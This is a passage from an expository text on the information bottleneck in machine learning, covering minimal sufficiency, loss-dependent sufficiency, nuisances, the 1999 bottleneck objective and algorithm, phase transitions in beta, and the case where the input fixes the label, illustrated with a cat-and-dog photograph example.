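This problem doesn't arise for a classifier, because it processes one photograph at a time. Domb notes that with K labels the posterior has at most K − 1 free numbers, since the K probabilities add up to 1. That is at most 999 numbers for a thousand classes and one for two classes.

A bounded number of coordinates can still hold a lot of information. Suppose the probabilities of Y = 1 for the four photographs were 0.90, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.10. No two are equal, so the only sufficient grouping is a/b/c/d, and the minimal sufficient representation is the photograph itself, at 2 bits. Real photographs are probably like this, because some cats are a little blurred or look slightly like foxes, and two photographs would seldom have exactly the same label probabilities. The minimal sufficient representation then compresses almost nothing. When the input varies continuously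 and the label probabilities vary smoothly with it, H(Z*) is infinite and every sufficient representation has infinite I(X;Z), so "smallest I(X;Z)" can't distinguish between them. The statisticians' definition still works, because the posterior map is still a function of every sufficient representation.

Exact minimal sufficient representations exist, but they are often too large to be useful, so there is still a practical reason to relax sufficiency. Tishby and colleagues came close to saying this in 1999, when they linked the existence of sufficient statistics to the ability to compress heavily with almost no loss.

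A different argument against existence is mistaken. Mukherjee (2019), in *General Information Bottleneck Objectives and their Applications to Machine Learning*, argues that a compressed representation can never be exactly sufficient because I(X;f(X)) equals H(X) for every function f when X is discrete. In fact, I(X;f(X)) equals H(f(X)), which equals H(X) only if f sends different inputs to different outputs. Naming the animal is a counterexample because it keeps 1 of the 2 bits and loses no information about the label.

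### Sufficient for which purpose?

Suppose b, the cat by night, has the label 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, perhaps because annotators find it harder to recognise. The label is then 1 in 45% of cases, and I(X;Y) is 0.421 bits. Since a and b now have different label probabilities, the minimal sufficient representation is a/b/cd, which takes 1.5 bits.

Merging a and b now loses information about the label. Somebody who sees only "cat" knows that the label is 1 with probability 0.8, and I(Z;Y) falls from 0.421 to 0.397 bits, so ab/cd is no longer sufficient. The error rate doesn't change, however, because the best guess is still 1 for both cats and 0 for both dogs. It is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.15 with separate groups and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 with the merger. The extra half bit needed to keep a and b separate therefore doesn't reduce the number of mistakes.

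Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, builds a theory on this observation. A loss assigns a penalty to each prediction given the true label. Sevetlidis calls a representation Z Bayes-sufficient for a given loss if predicting from Z can achieve the lowest expected loss possible when predicting from X. When every input has a single best prediction, we can group inputs by that prediction. A representation is then Bayes-sufficient if it determines the input's group, and Bayes-minimal if the group also determines the representation.

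Minimizing different losses therefore requires different information from the same data. The zero-one loss counts mistakes, so minimizing it requires only the most probable label. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, 0 or 1, so minimizing it requires the probability. The log loss, the usual training objective for classifiers, is log(1/q), where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. Minimizing it requires the probabilities of all the labels, so it is the loss that matches I(Z;Y). The lowest average log loss achievable from Z is H(Y|Z), which rises from 0.572 to 0.595 bits when a and b are merged.

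The answer changes if predicting 1 when the label is 0 incurs three times the loss of the opposite mistake. Predicting 1 is then better only when the probability of label 1 exceeds 0.75, which is true for a and false for b, so the night-time cat belongs with the dogs.

| Loss | What Z must determine | Coarsest sufficient grouping | I(X;Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | the more probable label | ab/cd | 1 |
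| Threefold cost for a wrong 1 | whether p(Y = 1) exceeds 0.75 | a/bcd | 0.811 |
| Brier | p(Y = 1) | a/b/cd | 1.5 |
| Log | all label probabilities | a/b/cd | 1.5 |

With two labels, a representation must keep the same information to minimize the Brier loss as to minimize the log loss. With more labels, simpler losses can require less information than these two. For example, if Y is a rating of 1, 2 or 3 stars and the loss is the squared error of a predicted rating, the representation only needs to preserve the average rating, so it can group a film certain to get 2 stars with one equally likely to get 1 or 3.

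The posterior map is sufficient for all these losses. If p(y|z) = p(y|x), any prediction has the same expected loss given z as given x, so the best prediction for x can still be made from z. Armstrong makes the same point using the statistician David Blackwell's work from the 1950s, which compared sources of information by their value in all decision problems. By that standard, an input and a sufficient statistic of it are equivalent.

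Whether the information criterion is the right one therefore depends on how much is known about how the classifier will be used. If people will only ever read off the top label, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) is too strict, since it rules out the harmless merger in the altered example. If a hospital or an insurer may later set its own penalties for errors, or want to send doubtful cases to a person, the distinction between 0.9 and 0.7 is worth keeping. Tishby's principle treats such distinctions as relevant by default, because its measure of relevance does not include a particular loss function.

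In the loss-based version, too, a minimal representation may not exist. Suppose three inputs have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to the positive class. Under the zero-one loss, either label is equally good for the middle input, so it can be grouped with either of the others. Both groupings are Bayes-sufficient. A function of both must merge all three inputs, so a classifier could not give the first and third different labels. So no Bayes-sufficient representation is a function of all the others, and Sevetlidis defines Bayes-minimality only for the case without such ties.

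### What minimality leaves open

Even when the label and the joint distribution are fixed, minimality determines a representation only up to changes that leave mutual information unchanged. Three kinds of change matter for neural networks.

Any one-to-one recoding of a minimal sufficient Z is also minimal sufficient. Achille and Soatto propose choosing, among these equivalent codes, one whose components are as close to independent as possible. The principle itself does not require this. It also doesn't require that a simple final step be able to read the label from the code, an issue that comes up when people train networks with the bottleneck objective.

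A minimal representation can also have a large dimension, as Achille and Soatto stress. A layer of 1,000 neurons that are all 1 for cats and all 0 for dogs holds 1 bit about the photograph, the same as a single neuron. Domb's limit of K − 1 numbers shows that a compact version exists, but a network need not use it.

The encoder may also add any amount of noise that is independent of the photograph, such as the coin toss in the table. This noise is harmless in this sense, although the later layers of a real network would have to learn to ignore it.

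### Nuisances

What does a sufficient representation gain from being minimal? One answer is that it discards whatever affects the photograph without bearing on the label. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as a variable N that affects X and is independent of Y, such as the time of day in the example. They prove that if Z is sufficient and depends on N only through the input,

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

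The proof uses only tools from the previous sections.

1. The encoder sees only X, so what Z holds about the pair (Y,N) cannot exceed I(X;Z).
2. That information splits into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).
3. Since N and Y are independent, H(Y|N) = H(Y). Knowing N as well as Z cannot raise the uncertainty about Y, so I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y).
4. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Rearranging gives the inequality.

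For the photograph, the bound is 2 − 0.531 = 1.469 bits, and the photograph holds 1 bit about the time of day. For the representation that names the animal, the bound is 0.469 bits and the true value is zero. Lowering I(X;Z) while keeping Z sufficient therefore removes information about nuisances, including ones that nobody has listed. This is useful because the designer of an image classifier cannot list every kind of lighting, background and camera angle.

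If Z is not sufficient, I(Z;Y) may be smaller than I(X;Y), and the last step fails. For example, an encoder that outputs the time of day has I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) = 0.469 bits but holds a full bit about the nuisance. N must also be independent of the label to count as a nuisance in this sense. The grass behind cows does not qualify, because it is correlated with the label. When the animal is in plain view, the grass may leave p(y|x) unchanged, and a minimal representation then keeps no separate record of it. When the animal is blurred, the grass shifts the label probabilities, and a sufficient representation has to keep its effect on them. A classifier that uses this representation may then misclassify a cow on a beach, and neither sufficiency nor minimality prevents this.

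Achille and Soatto also show that the bound is nearly tight. There is always some nuisance for which

I(Z;N) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) − ε,

with ε between 0 and H(Y|X). If the input fixes the label, ε is zero. A sufficient Z is then minimal exactly when it holds no information about any nuisance. In other cases they treat ε as negligible, on the ground that H(Y|X) is usually tiny next to I(X;Z). That is fair for an early layer with thousands of bits about the photograph. It isn't fair for a nearly minimal representation with unreliable labels. For the one that names the animal, the bound and H(Y|X) are both 0.469 bits.

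The link between minimality and nuisances does not depend on ε being small. Every sufficient Z determines Z*, so by the data processing inequality Z* holds no more information about any nuisance than Z does. Conversely, if Z keeps more than the minimum, it distinguishes some photographs with the same label probabilities. Let N record which member of its group a photograph is, scaled so that N has the same distribution in every group. (When the groups differ in make-up, this takes a little added randomness.) Since the label is also independent of the photograph within each group, N is independent of the label. Then I(Z;N) = I(X;Z) − H(Z*), the whole excess over the minimum. In the example, N is the time of day, and the photograph itself holds 2 − 1 = 1 bit about it.

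So a sufficient representation is minimal if and only if it is what Achille and Soatto call maximally insensitive: for each nuisance, no sufficient representation contains less information about it. This is a weaker property than invariance, which requires the representation to contain no information about the nuisance. For example, suppose each photograph is determined by its label and a random number N between 0 and 1, which is independent of the label. The photograph shows a cat if N is below 0.1, a dog if N is above 0.9, and the animal named by the label otherwise. The animal then matches the label nine times in ten, as in the original example. But the name of the animal contains 0.2 bits of information about N, since a cat rules out the highest values and a dog the lowest. Every sufficient representation determines the animal, so none can be invariant to N.

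In a layered network, if a layer Z₂ computes its activity from Z₁ and is still sufficient, the inequality implies that I(Z₂;N) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂) − I(X;Y). Reducing the information shared between the layers therefore lowers the limit on what Z₂ can hold about nuisances. Achille and Soatto give two examples: pooling, which summarises the activity of neighbouring neurons, and dropout, which silences neurons at random during training. A deeper network discards more nuisances only if training keeps the last layer sufficient, which they note gets harder as the network grows.

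They also looked at what a trained network discards. They trained a classifier to recognise 40 yes-or-no attributes in photographs of faces, while penalising the amount of information its weights held about the training set. A second network then generated faces meant to produce the same representation as a given photograph. With a weak penalty, the generated face resembled the original, including the background. With a stronger penalty, hair colour, sex and expression stayed the same, but the background and hair style varied from one generated face to the next. The pictures fit the theory, but they don't measure I(Z;N), and the penalty acted on the weights, not directly on I(X;Z).

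## Trading compression against prediction: the 1999 method

Exact sufficiency allows little compression of real photographs, because hardly any two have the same label probabilities. The method that Tishby and colleagues published in 1999 lets a representation lose some information about the label if it also discards enough information about the input. A single number, β, sets how many bits about the input it must discard to justify losing one bit about the label.

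### Relevance in place of a distortion measure

The method grew out of rate-distortion theory, Shannon's theory of lossy compression. A distortion function d(x,z) measures how poorly z represents x. The rate, I(X;Z), is a lower limit on the average number of bits per input needed to specify z. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest I(X;Z) among encoders whose average distortion is at most D.

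The theory requires someone to choose a distortion function first. Tishby and colleagues saw this as its main problem, since choosing the function arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features matter. In their example of speech, the parts of a sound wave that a listener uses depend on the auditory nervous system and on the sounds the listener heard early in life, so it is practically impossible to write down the correct distortion function. The same difficulty arises with the four photographs of a cat and a dog by day and by night. A distortion function that compared pixels would probably put the cat by day closer to the dog by day than to the cat by night. It would then favour the encoder that merges a and c, which loses half of the relevant information.

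"The Information Bottleneck Method" uses a second variable, Y, to define which information in X is relevant. If X is a speech recording and Y is its transcript, X can be compressed enormously without losing any words, because the transcript's entropy is orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound wave. If the goal is to recognise the speaker, Y is the speaker's identity, and other features of the same recording become relevant. The paper suggests the same approach for protein sequences, with the folded structure as Y, and for the firing of nerve cells, with the stimulus as Y. The method needs the joint distribution p(x,y) but no distortion function.

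The underlying optimisation problem predates the 1999 paper. Witsenhausen and Wyner (1975), in *A conditional entropy bound for a pair of discrete random variables*, asked how small H(Y|Z) can be for a given H(X|Z), when Z and Y are independent given X. Since H(X) and H(Y) are fixed, this is equivalent to asking how large I(Z;Y) can be for a given I(X;Z). They studied the question for its uses in information theory. The 1999 paper introduced the idea that Y defines what is worth keeping about X.

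### The objective

The constrained problem is to find, among all encoders that keep a required amount of information about the label, the one with the smallest I(X;Z). One can equally fix I(X;Z) and look for the largest I(Z;Y). The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the quantity being minimised, with a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. This gives the bottleneck objective, minimised over all encoders p(z|x):

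I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

The weight β says how much a bit about the label is worth in bits about the input. An extra bit about the photograph is worth keeping if it brings more than 1/β bits about the label. (Some authors put the weight on I(X;Z) instead, among them Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, so a large β here is a small one there.)

At β = 0 only compression counts, so the best Z is a constant. A constant remains optimal up to β = 1 because, under the chain Y–X–Z, I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Z). The objective therefore cannot fall below zero for β ≤ 1, and a constant Z already gives zero. For larger β, keeping some information about X can lower the objective below zero.

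The choice of mutual information to measure both compression and prediction rested at first on intuition, as Zaidi and colleagues note. Later work connected it with a coding problem. A sender transmits a message about a long run of photographs, and a receiver uses the message to assign probabilities to each photograph's label and is scored by log loss. If the message can use at most R bits per photograph, the lowest achievable average loss is the smallest H(Y|Z) among representations Z with I(X;Z) ≤ R. The rate is an average over the run, so it can be half a bit per photograph even though no single photograph could have a message half a bit long.

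### Three equations for the best encoder

Tishby and colleagues showed that the best encoder satisfies three equations. With divergences in bits, they are:

1. p(z|x) = p(z) 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))) / S(x)
2. p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)
3. p(y|z) = Σₓ p(x,y) p(z|x) / p(z)

S(x) is the sum of the numerators over all z, so the probabilities for each x add up to 1. Equations 2 and 3 follow from the chain and hold for any encoder. Equation 1 is the condition for a minimum. An input x goes mostly to values z whose label probabilities resemble its own, and a larger β strengthens this preference.

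The derivation runs as follows.

1. Treat each p(z|x) as an unknown, and add a multiplier for each x to keep its probabilities adding up to 1.
2. Differentiate the objective with respect to p(z|x). The encoder also affects p(z) and p(y|z), but those contributions cancel. At a minimum, log₂(p(z|x)/p(z)) − β Σ p(y|x) log₂(p(y|z)/p(y)), summed over y, has the same value for every z.
3. The sum over y equals D(p(y|x)‖p(y)) − D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)). The first divergence doesn't involve z, so it can move into the part that depends on x alone.
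4. What remains is log₂(p(z|x)/p(z)) + β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) = a number that depends only on x. Solving for p(z|x) gives equation 1.

In rate-distortion theory the best encoder has the same form, with d(x,z) in place of the divergence. So D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) plays the part of the distortion, although nobody put it there. Tishby and colleagues regarded it as the "correct" distortion for this problem. A shorter route starts from the earlier result that the lost relevant information, I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), is the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) over all pairs (x,z). The objective is therefore

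I(X;Z) + β × (average divergence) − βI(X;Y),

and its last term does not depend on the encoder. Minimising it means compressing X while keeping the average divergence low.

The information bottleneck problem is much harder than the rate-distortion problem because its distortion depends on p(y|z), which changes with the encoder. In rate-distortion theory, d(x,z) is a fixed table.

### The alternating algorithm

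Equation 1 has the encoder on both sides, because p(z) and p(y|z) come from it. The 1999 paper turns this into a procedure, a relative of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that computes rate-distortion functions. One chooses β and a number of values for Z, and starts with some encoder, for instance a random one. Then one repeats three steps:

1. Compute p(z) from the encoder with equation 2.
2. Compute p(y|z) with equation 3, that is, average the label probabilities of the inputs that lead to each z.
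3. Compute the divergence between every p(y|x) and every p(y|z), and obtain a new encoder from equation 1.

The procedure stops when the encoder barely changes from one pass to the next. Suppose β is 1.81 and Z has two values, "cat" and "dog". The first encoder for the four photographs names the wrong animal with probability 0.3. The label is then 1 in 66% of the "cat" cases and 34% of the "dog" cases. Step 3 gives a new encoder that lowers the error to 0.277. The next two passes lower it to 0.253 and 0.229, the tenth pass gives 0.122, and the error settles at 0.1.

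The values of the objective always converge. Each step minimises the same quantity, I(X;Z) plus β times the average divergence, over one of the three tables p(z), p(y|z) and p(z|x) while the other two stay fixed, so the quantity never rises, and it cannot go below zero. But it is convex (bowl-shaped) only in each table separately, not in all three together, so the result can depend on the starting point, as Tishby and colleagues noted in 1999. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026) finds, for a wider family of objectives that includes the original, that the values never rise but are not guaranteed to reach a global minimum.

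The simplest place for the iteration to get stuck is the constant encoder. If every photograph has the same p(z|x), then every z has the same label probabilities, all divergences for a given photograph are equal, and step 3 returns the encoder it started from. This happens at β = 1.81 and also at β = 1,000, where a constant encoder is a very poor choice.

### The four photographs

The best encoder for this example is known exactly. The label probabilities of a photograph depend only on the animal, so the problem reduces to two equally likely animals and a label that disagrees with the animal one time in ten. Zaidi and colleagues explain that for such a symmetric pair, the best Z names the animal and is wrong with some probability δ. *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (2018) traces the optimal curve to Mrs. Gerber's Lemma. Roughly, the lemma is that a plot of the uncertainty about a noisy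 copy of a binary variable against the uncertainty about the variable itself curves upward. By convexity, a Z whose values leave different amounts of uncertainty about the animal can do no better, on average, than a Z whose values all leave the same amount.

Write h(δ) for the entropy of a variable with probabilities δ and 1 − δ. The label disagrees with Z with probability γ = 0.1 + 0.8δ, and

I(X;Z) = 1 − h(δ)

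I(Z;Y) = 1 − h(γ)

Equation 1 links δ to β. For the cat by day, the odds that Z is "cat" are (1 − δ)/δ. By the equation they must equal 2 raised to β times the difference between the two divergences, and this difference is 0.8 log₂((1 − γ)/γ). Hence

β = log₂((1 − δ)/δ) / (0.8 log₂((1 − γ)/γ))

| β | δ | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5625 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.57 | 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
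| 1.60 | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| 1.66 | 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.173 |
| 1.81 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 2.03 | 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
| 2.72 | 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| 3.95 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.528 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 0.531 |

As δ approaches one half, both logarithms approach zero and their ratio approaches 1/0.8, so β approaches 1/0.64 = 1.5625. Below that value, no encoder does better than a constant Z.

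The row for δ = 0.1 can be checked by hand against equation 1, at the more exact β = 1.811. Here γ = 0.18, so p(y|z) is (0.82, 0.18) for "cat" and (0.18, 0.82) for "dog". For the cat by day, whose label probabilities are (0.9, 0.1):

- Divergence from "cat": 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.82) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.18) = 0.036 bits
- Divergence from "dog": 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.18) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.82) = 1.786 bits
- Numerator for "cat": 0.5 × 2^(−1.811 × 0.036) = 0.478
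- Numerator for "dog": 0.5 × 2^(−1.811 × 1.786) = 0.053

The sum is 0.531, and 0.478/0.531 = 0.9, so the encoder identifies the animal correctly nine times in ten, as expected. The sum matches the relevant information to three digits only by coincidence, because of the units used.

At this β the noisy encoder brings the objective to 0.531 − 1.811 × 0.320 = −0.048. A constant encoder gives 0, and naming the animal without error gives 1 − 1.811 × 0.531 = 0.038, which is worse than keeping nothing. The noise helps because the last fraction of a bit about the animal adds little to the prediction of an unreliable label, so keeping it raises the objective at this β.

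### The information curve

The information curve gives the largest I(Z;Y) attainable for each value of I(X;Z). In the example it starts at (0, 0), passes through the points in the table and becomes flat at (1, 0.531).

The curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upward. Given two encoders on the curve, we can toss a biased coin for each photograph to decide which one to use, and record the result in Z. Both I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are then weighted averages of the values for the two encoders. So every point on the straight line between the two encoders' points is attainable, and the curve cannot lie below that line.

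In the information plane, encoders with the same value of the objective lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. Lowering the objective moves this line upward. The best encoder is at the last point where the rising line touches the attainable region, so the curve bounding the region also has slope 1/β there. At δ = 0.1 the slope is 1/1.81 = 0.55, so a small increase in information about the photograph brings 0.55 times as much information about the label. As β grows, the point of contact moves right along the curve, where the same increase brings less information about the label. Some curves contain straight segments, and all the encoders on such a segment are optimal for the same β.

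The curves have a slope of at most 1 at the origin, because I(Z;Y) never exceeds I(X;Z), so Tishby and colleagues were wrong to write that the slope there is infinite. In the example it is 0.64, so the optimal Z carries no information about X until β exceeds 1/0.64.

### Critical values of β

Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, studied the first threshold in general. If the curve is smooth, the threshold is the inverse of its steepest slope, which by concavity is the slope at the origin. They also derived formulas that estimate the threshold from above using data. For two equally common classes whose labels are flipped with probability ε, the estimate is 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.5625 for flips one time in ten, 2.78 for one time in five and 25 for two times in five. When labels are nearly random, a system trained with a β of 5 or 10, which may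 look reasonable, would therefore learn nothing.

They tested this on handwritten zeros and ones with a fifth of the labels flipped, using a neural-network approximation of the objective. Accuracy stayed at chance until β reached about 3.25, somewhat above the theoretical 2.78. The networks may account for part of such a gap. In the same series of experiments, a network with 128 neurons per hidden layer started to learn at a higher β than one with 512, so using too small a network seems to have an effect similar to adding label noise. On small colour photographs in ten classes, with a fifth of the labels corrupted, the estimated threshold was 1.0483 and the observed one was 1.048.

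According to Wu and colleagues, a representation first picks up the largest group of inputs that have confident labels and belong to a class that is rare elsewhere. In the full set of ten handwritten digits, that group was the easily recognised 1s.

Further thresholds can follow. Tishby and colleagues described how clusters, each a value of Z together with the inputs that mostly lead to it, split at critical values of β. They called these splits second-order phase transitions, a physics term for changes that set in gradually, like the movement of δ away from 0.5 in the table.

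When annotators label the cat by night correctly only 70% of the time, the example has two such values. From β of about 1.94, the best Z separates cats from dogs. The two cats still share a symbol, because separating them takes up to half a bit more and adds only about 0.02 bits of information about the label. A third cluster appears when β reaches about 16.

*Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) derives a formula for all the critical values of β. It uses the maximum correlation between X and Y, which is the highest correlation that any numerical function of the input can have with any numerical function of the label. This correlation is calculated separately for the inputs that share each value of Z, and the formula uses the largest result. A cluster can split when the square of its maximum correlation reaches 1/β. Before any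 split, all four original photographs share one value of Z, and the correlation between animal and label is 0.8. Its square is 0.64, so the formula gives 1.5625 again. For the two cats with label probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, the square is 0.1²/(0.8 × 0.2) = 1/16.

In a problem with three inputs and three labels, the formula matched both observed transitions. For four handwritten digits with corrupted labels, it predicted three transitions. The networks began to recognise the digits in order of how reliable their labels were, though one digit came earlier than predicted. Wu and Fischer conjectured that K classes allow at most K − 1 transitions. If every new cluster counts as a transition, the altered cat example is an exception, because it has two labels but gains clusters at two values of β. The conjecture is more plausible when all inputs of a class have the same label probabilities.

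Something similar happens when X and Y are continuous and jointly Gaussian (each bell-shaped, with a linear relation between them). The best Z is a linear projection of X with added noise, and Zaidi and colleagues describe how Z gains one dimension at each critical β. When X and Y are single numbers with correlation 0.8, the threshold is again 1/0.64.

The splits also suggest a way to avoid bad starting points. Deterministic annealing begins with one cluster and a small β, then raises β slowly and follows the clusters as they divide, though the splits are hard to locate in practice. In *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck*, Slonim and Tishby worked in the opposite direction. They started with every input in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters whose merger lost the least information about Y. They then used the result to initialize the three equations and lowered β.

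The data were words from online discussion groups, and Y was the group. For two groups on related topics, atheism and religion, sorting 5,765 different words into 50 clusters lost about 0.1% of the relevant information, and 6 clusters kept about 90% of it. With all 20 groups, 50 clusters kept about 70% of the information that 5,148 words carried about the group. In the information plane, these clusters lay below the curve given by the three equations, because each word had to belong to exactly one cluster and random encoders were not allowed. Fixing the number of clusters also limits the result, since the best result with m clusters follows the true curve up to some critical β and then falls below it.

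### Minimal sufficiency as the limit of large β

Exact minimal sufficiency is the far end of the curve. The posterior map Z*, which sends each input to its label probabilities, loses no relevant information, so its I(X;Z) plus β times its lost information is just H(Z*). The best encoder for a given β must do at least as well:

I(X;Z) + βI(X;Y|Z) ≤ H(Z*)

Both terms on the left are non-negative, so if H(Z*) is finite, the lost information is at most H(Z*)/β, which goes to zero as β grows. I(X;Z) also never exceeds H(Z*), the least information about X that a sufficient representation can have. In the limit of large β, Z is therefore sufficient and minimal.

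The four-photograph example does not quite reach this limit at any finite β. Equation 1 gives every z a positive probability as long as the divergences are finite, so δ stays above zero. The remaining error shrinks quickly as β grows, though, and is about one in 43 million at β = 10.

The relaxation is useful because it can ignore distinctions that hardly help predict the label. When the label probabilities are 0.90, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.10, a sufficient representation needs the full 2 bits. Merging the first two photographs and the last two reduces this to 1 bit and loses about 0.0002 bits of relevant information. Separating 0.90 from 0.89 improves the objective only when β reaches about 3,800, so at any moderate β the best Z has two values.

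The method also works for continuous inputs for which every sufficient representation has infinite I(X;Z). For a finite β, the best encoder's I(X;Z) is at most βI(X;Y), since otherwise a constant representation would do better. The method doesn't determine β. "The information bottleneck method" (1999) proposes varying β to explore the whole trade-off, but a user who needs one representation still has to decide how many bits of I(X;Z) to accept for each additional bit about the label.

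### Solving a smaller problem

Equation 1 depends on the input only through p(y|x). Two photographs with the same label probabilities therefore get the same p(z|x), so any solution treats the cat by day and the cat by night alike. In August 2026 Armstrong proved a much more general result. Replacing X with any statistic of it that is sufficient for Y, such as the animal in place of the photograph, changes neither the information curve nor the minimum of the objective at any β. Every optimal encoder for the statistic gives one for the full input, and every optimal encoder for the full input arises in this way. The result also covers continuous inputs and the coding problem with messages of any fixed length. Peter Harremoës and Tishby had sketched the idea for finite sets in 2007.

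The proof uses the averaging step described earlier, which removes exactly the information that Z keeps about differences between inputs with the same value of the statistic. An encoder whose objective is within 0.01 bits of the minimum therefore keeps at most 0.01 bits of this information.

Using a sufficient statistic makes the tables smaller. If the statistic has K values and the label has M, each pass of the alternating algorithm works on a K × M table, however many pixels a photograph has. For the four photographs, the table shrinks from 4 × 2 to 2 × 2. But this requires already knowing a sufficient statistic. For photographs, the natural candidate is the posterior map, and knowing it means having solved the classification problem. Armstrong does not claim that the reduction is exact when the statistic is only approximately sufficient, as learned statistics usually are.

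### How many values Z needs

One also has to choose the number of values of Z before running the algorithm. Witsenhausen and Wyner showed in 1975 that one more than the number of values of X is always enough. The extra value is unnecessary for optimizing the objective, since for each β some best encoder has no more values than X, but it can be necessary for reaching every point on the curve. *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight* (Benger, Asoodeh and Chen, 2023) showed this with a counterexample to a 2003 claim by Ran Gilad-Bachrach, Amir Navot and Tishby that the extra value was unnecessary.

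The example has n equally likely inputs, where n is at least three. The label names the input with some probability and otherwise names one of the others uniformly at random. When I(X;Z) must be small, the best Z is a blank symbol part of the time and a noisy copy of the input the rest of the time, which takes n + 1 values. Above a certain I(X;Z), the blank disappears and n values suffice, so stronger compression needs more symbols here. The two claims differ because the curve begins with a straight segment, and every point on that segment minimizes the objective at the same β. The result for the objective guarantees an encoder with n values for at least one of those points, not for all of them.

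*On the Cardinality of Optimal Representations in the Binary-Source Information Bottleneck* (Tang and Chen, 2026) settled the case of two inputs in October 2026. If X has two values, a Z with two values reaches every point of the curve, regardless of the label probabilities or the number of labels. The proof describes each value of Z by one number q, the probability that X is 1 given that value. In an optimal representation, every such q minimises the same function on the interval from 0 to 1. This function bends downward on a single stretch of the interval, so it has at most two minimum points unless it is constant, and a separate construction handles the constant case. With three or more inputs, q becomes a list of probabilities and the argument fails, as it must, given the counterexample.

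Reducing the four photographs to the animal leaves an input with two values, and two values of Z are enough at every point of the curve. The general bound for four photographs would allow up to five.

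## When the input fixes the label

The 1999 method works smoothly on the four photographs because their labels are unreliable. In most classification datasets, each input appears once, with one label, so the label is a function of the input, Y = f(X). Sometimes this is also true outside the dataset, since a handwritten 7 usually is a 7. Often it holds only within the dataset, where some labels may be wrong. Kolchinsky and colleagues believe that many if not most real classification problems have this form. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) gives an exception, a medical dataset in which several doctors diagnose the same patients.

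### The label is a minimal sufficient representation

When Y = f(X), the label probabilities of an input are 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class. The posterior map therefore has one value per class, which makes it the label under another name. Since the posterior map is always minimal sufficient, so is the label, and for Z = Y

I(X;Z) = H(Y) = I(X;Y).

The second equality holds because H(Y|X) is zero. The minimal sufficient representation of the four photographs now keeps 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, whereas with unreliable labels it kept 1 bit about the input but only 0.531 bits about the label. For ten equally common classes, a minimal sufficient representation keeps log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and for a thousand it keeps 9.97 bits, however large the photographs are.

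### A curve with one corner

For any representation Z, I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z), because Y–X–Z is a Markov chain, and it cannot exceed H(Y). Kolchinsky and colleagues derive the information curve by showing that some encoder reaches the lower of these two limits. One such encoder sets Z to the label f(x) with probability α and to a blank symbol otherwise.

1. A blank gives no information about the label, so H(Y|Z) = (1 − α)H(Y) and I(Z;Y) = αH(Y).
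2. The encoder uses the photograph only to find its label. For somebody who knows the label, Z therefore adds nothing about the photograph, and I(X;Z|Y) = 0.
3. Since I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), I(X;Z) is also αH(Y).

As α goes from 0 to 1, the encoder moves up the diagonal from (0, 0) to (H(Y), H(Y)). Beyond that point, more information about the photograph cannot improve the prediction, and the curve is flat:

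largest I(Z;Y) = min(I(X;Z), H(Y))

Armstrong derives the same curve more quickly. The label is a sufficient statistic of the input, so replacing X with Y leaves the curve unchanged. The problem is then to compress the label while still predicting it, and each bit the representation keeps gives one bit of information about the label.

If we know the function f that maps each input to its label, we can write down an optimal encoder for every point on the information bottleneck curve. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) proves that the general problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.

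### Why varying β does not trace the curve

For β above 1, the two limits give

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − β)I(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − β)H(Y).

The first step uses I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Y). The second uses I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y), with the inequality reversed because 1 − β is negative. Both steps hold with equality only when I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = H(Y), so every β above 1 has the same solution, the corner of the curve. The following table gives the objective, in bits, for ten equally common classes. The lowest value in each column is the best.

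| Encoder | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the label half the time, otherwise blank | 0.83 | 0 | −1.66 | −14.95 |
| Copies the label | 1.66 | 0 | −3.32 | −29.90 |
| Copies the label and 3 irrelevant bits | 4.66 | 3 | −0.32 | −26.90 |

Below β = 1, a constant representation is best. At β = 1, the objective equals the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y), so every encoder on the diagonal achieves the minimum of zero. A user who slowly raises β from 0 to 10 would therefore see the solution jump directly from a constant to the full label at β = 1.

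In the information plane, the curve has slope 1 up to the corner and slope 0 after it. For every β above 1, the slope 1/β lies between these two values, so the corner is the optimum. Clusters normally split one after another as β passes a series of critical values. Here the critical values all equal 1, because the maximum correlation in Wu and Fischer's formula is 1 for any cluster that contains two or more classes.

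### Optimal but uninteresting representations

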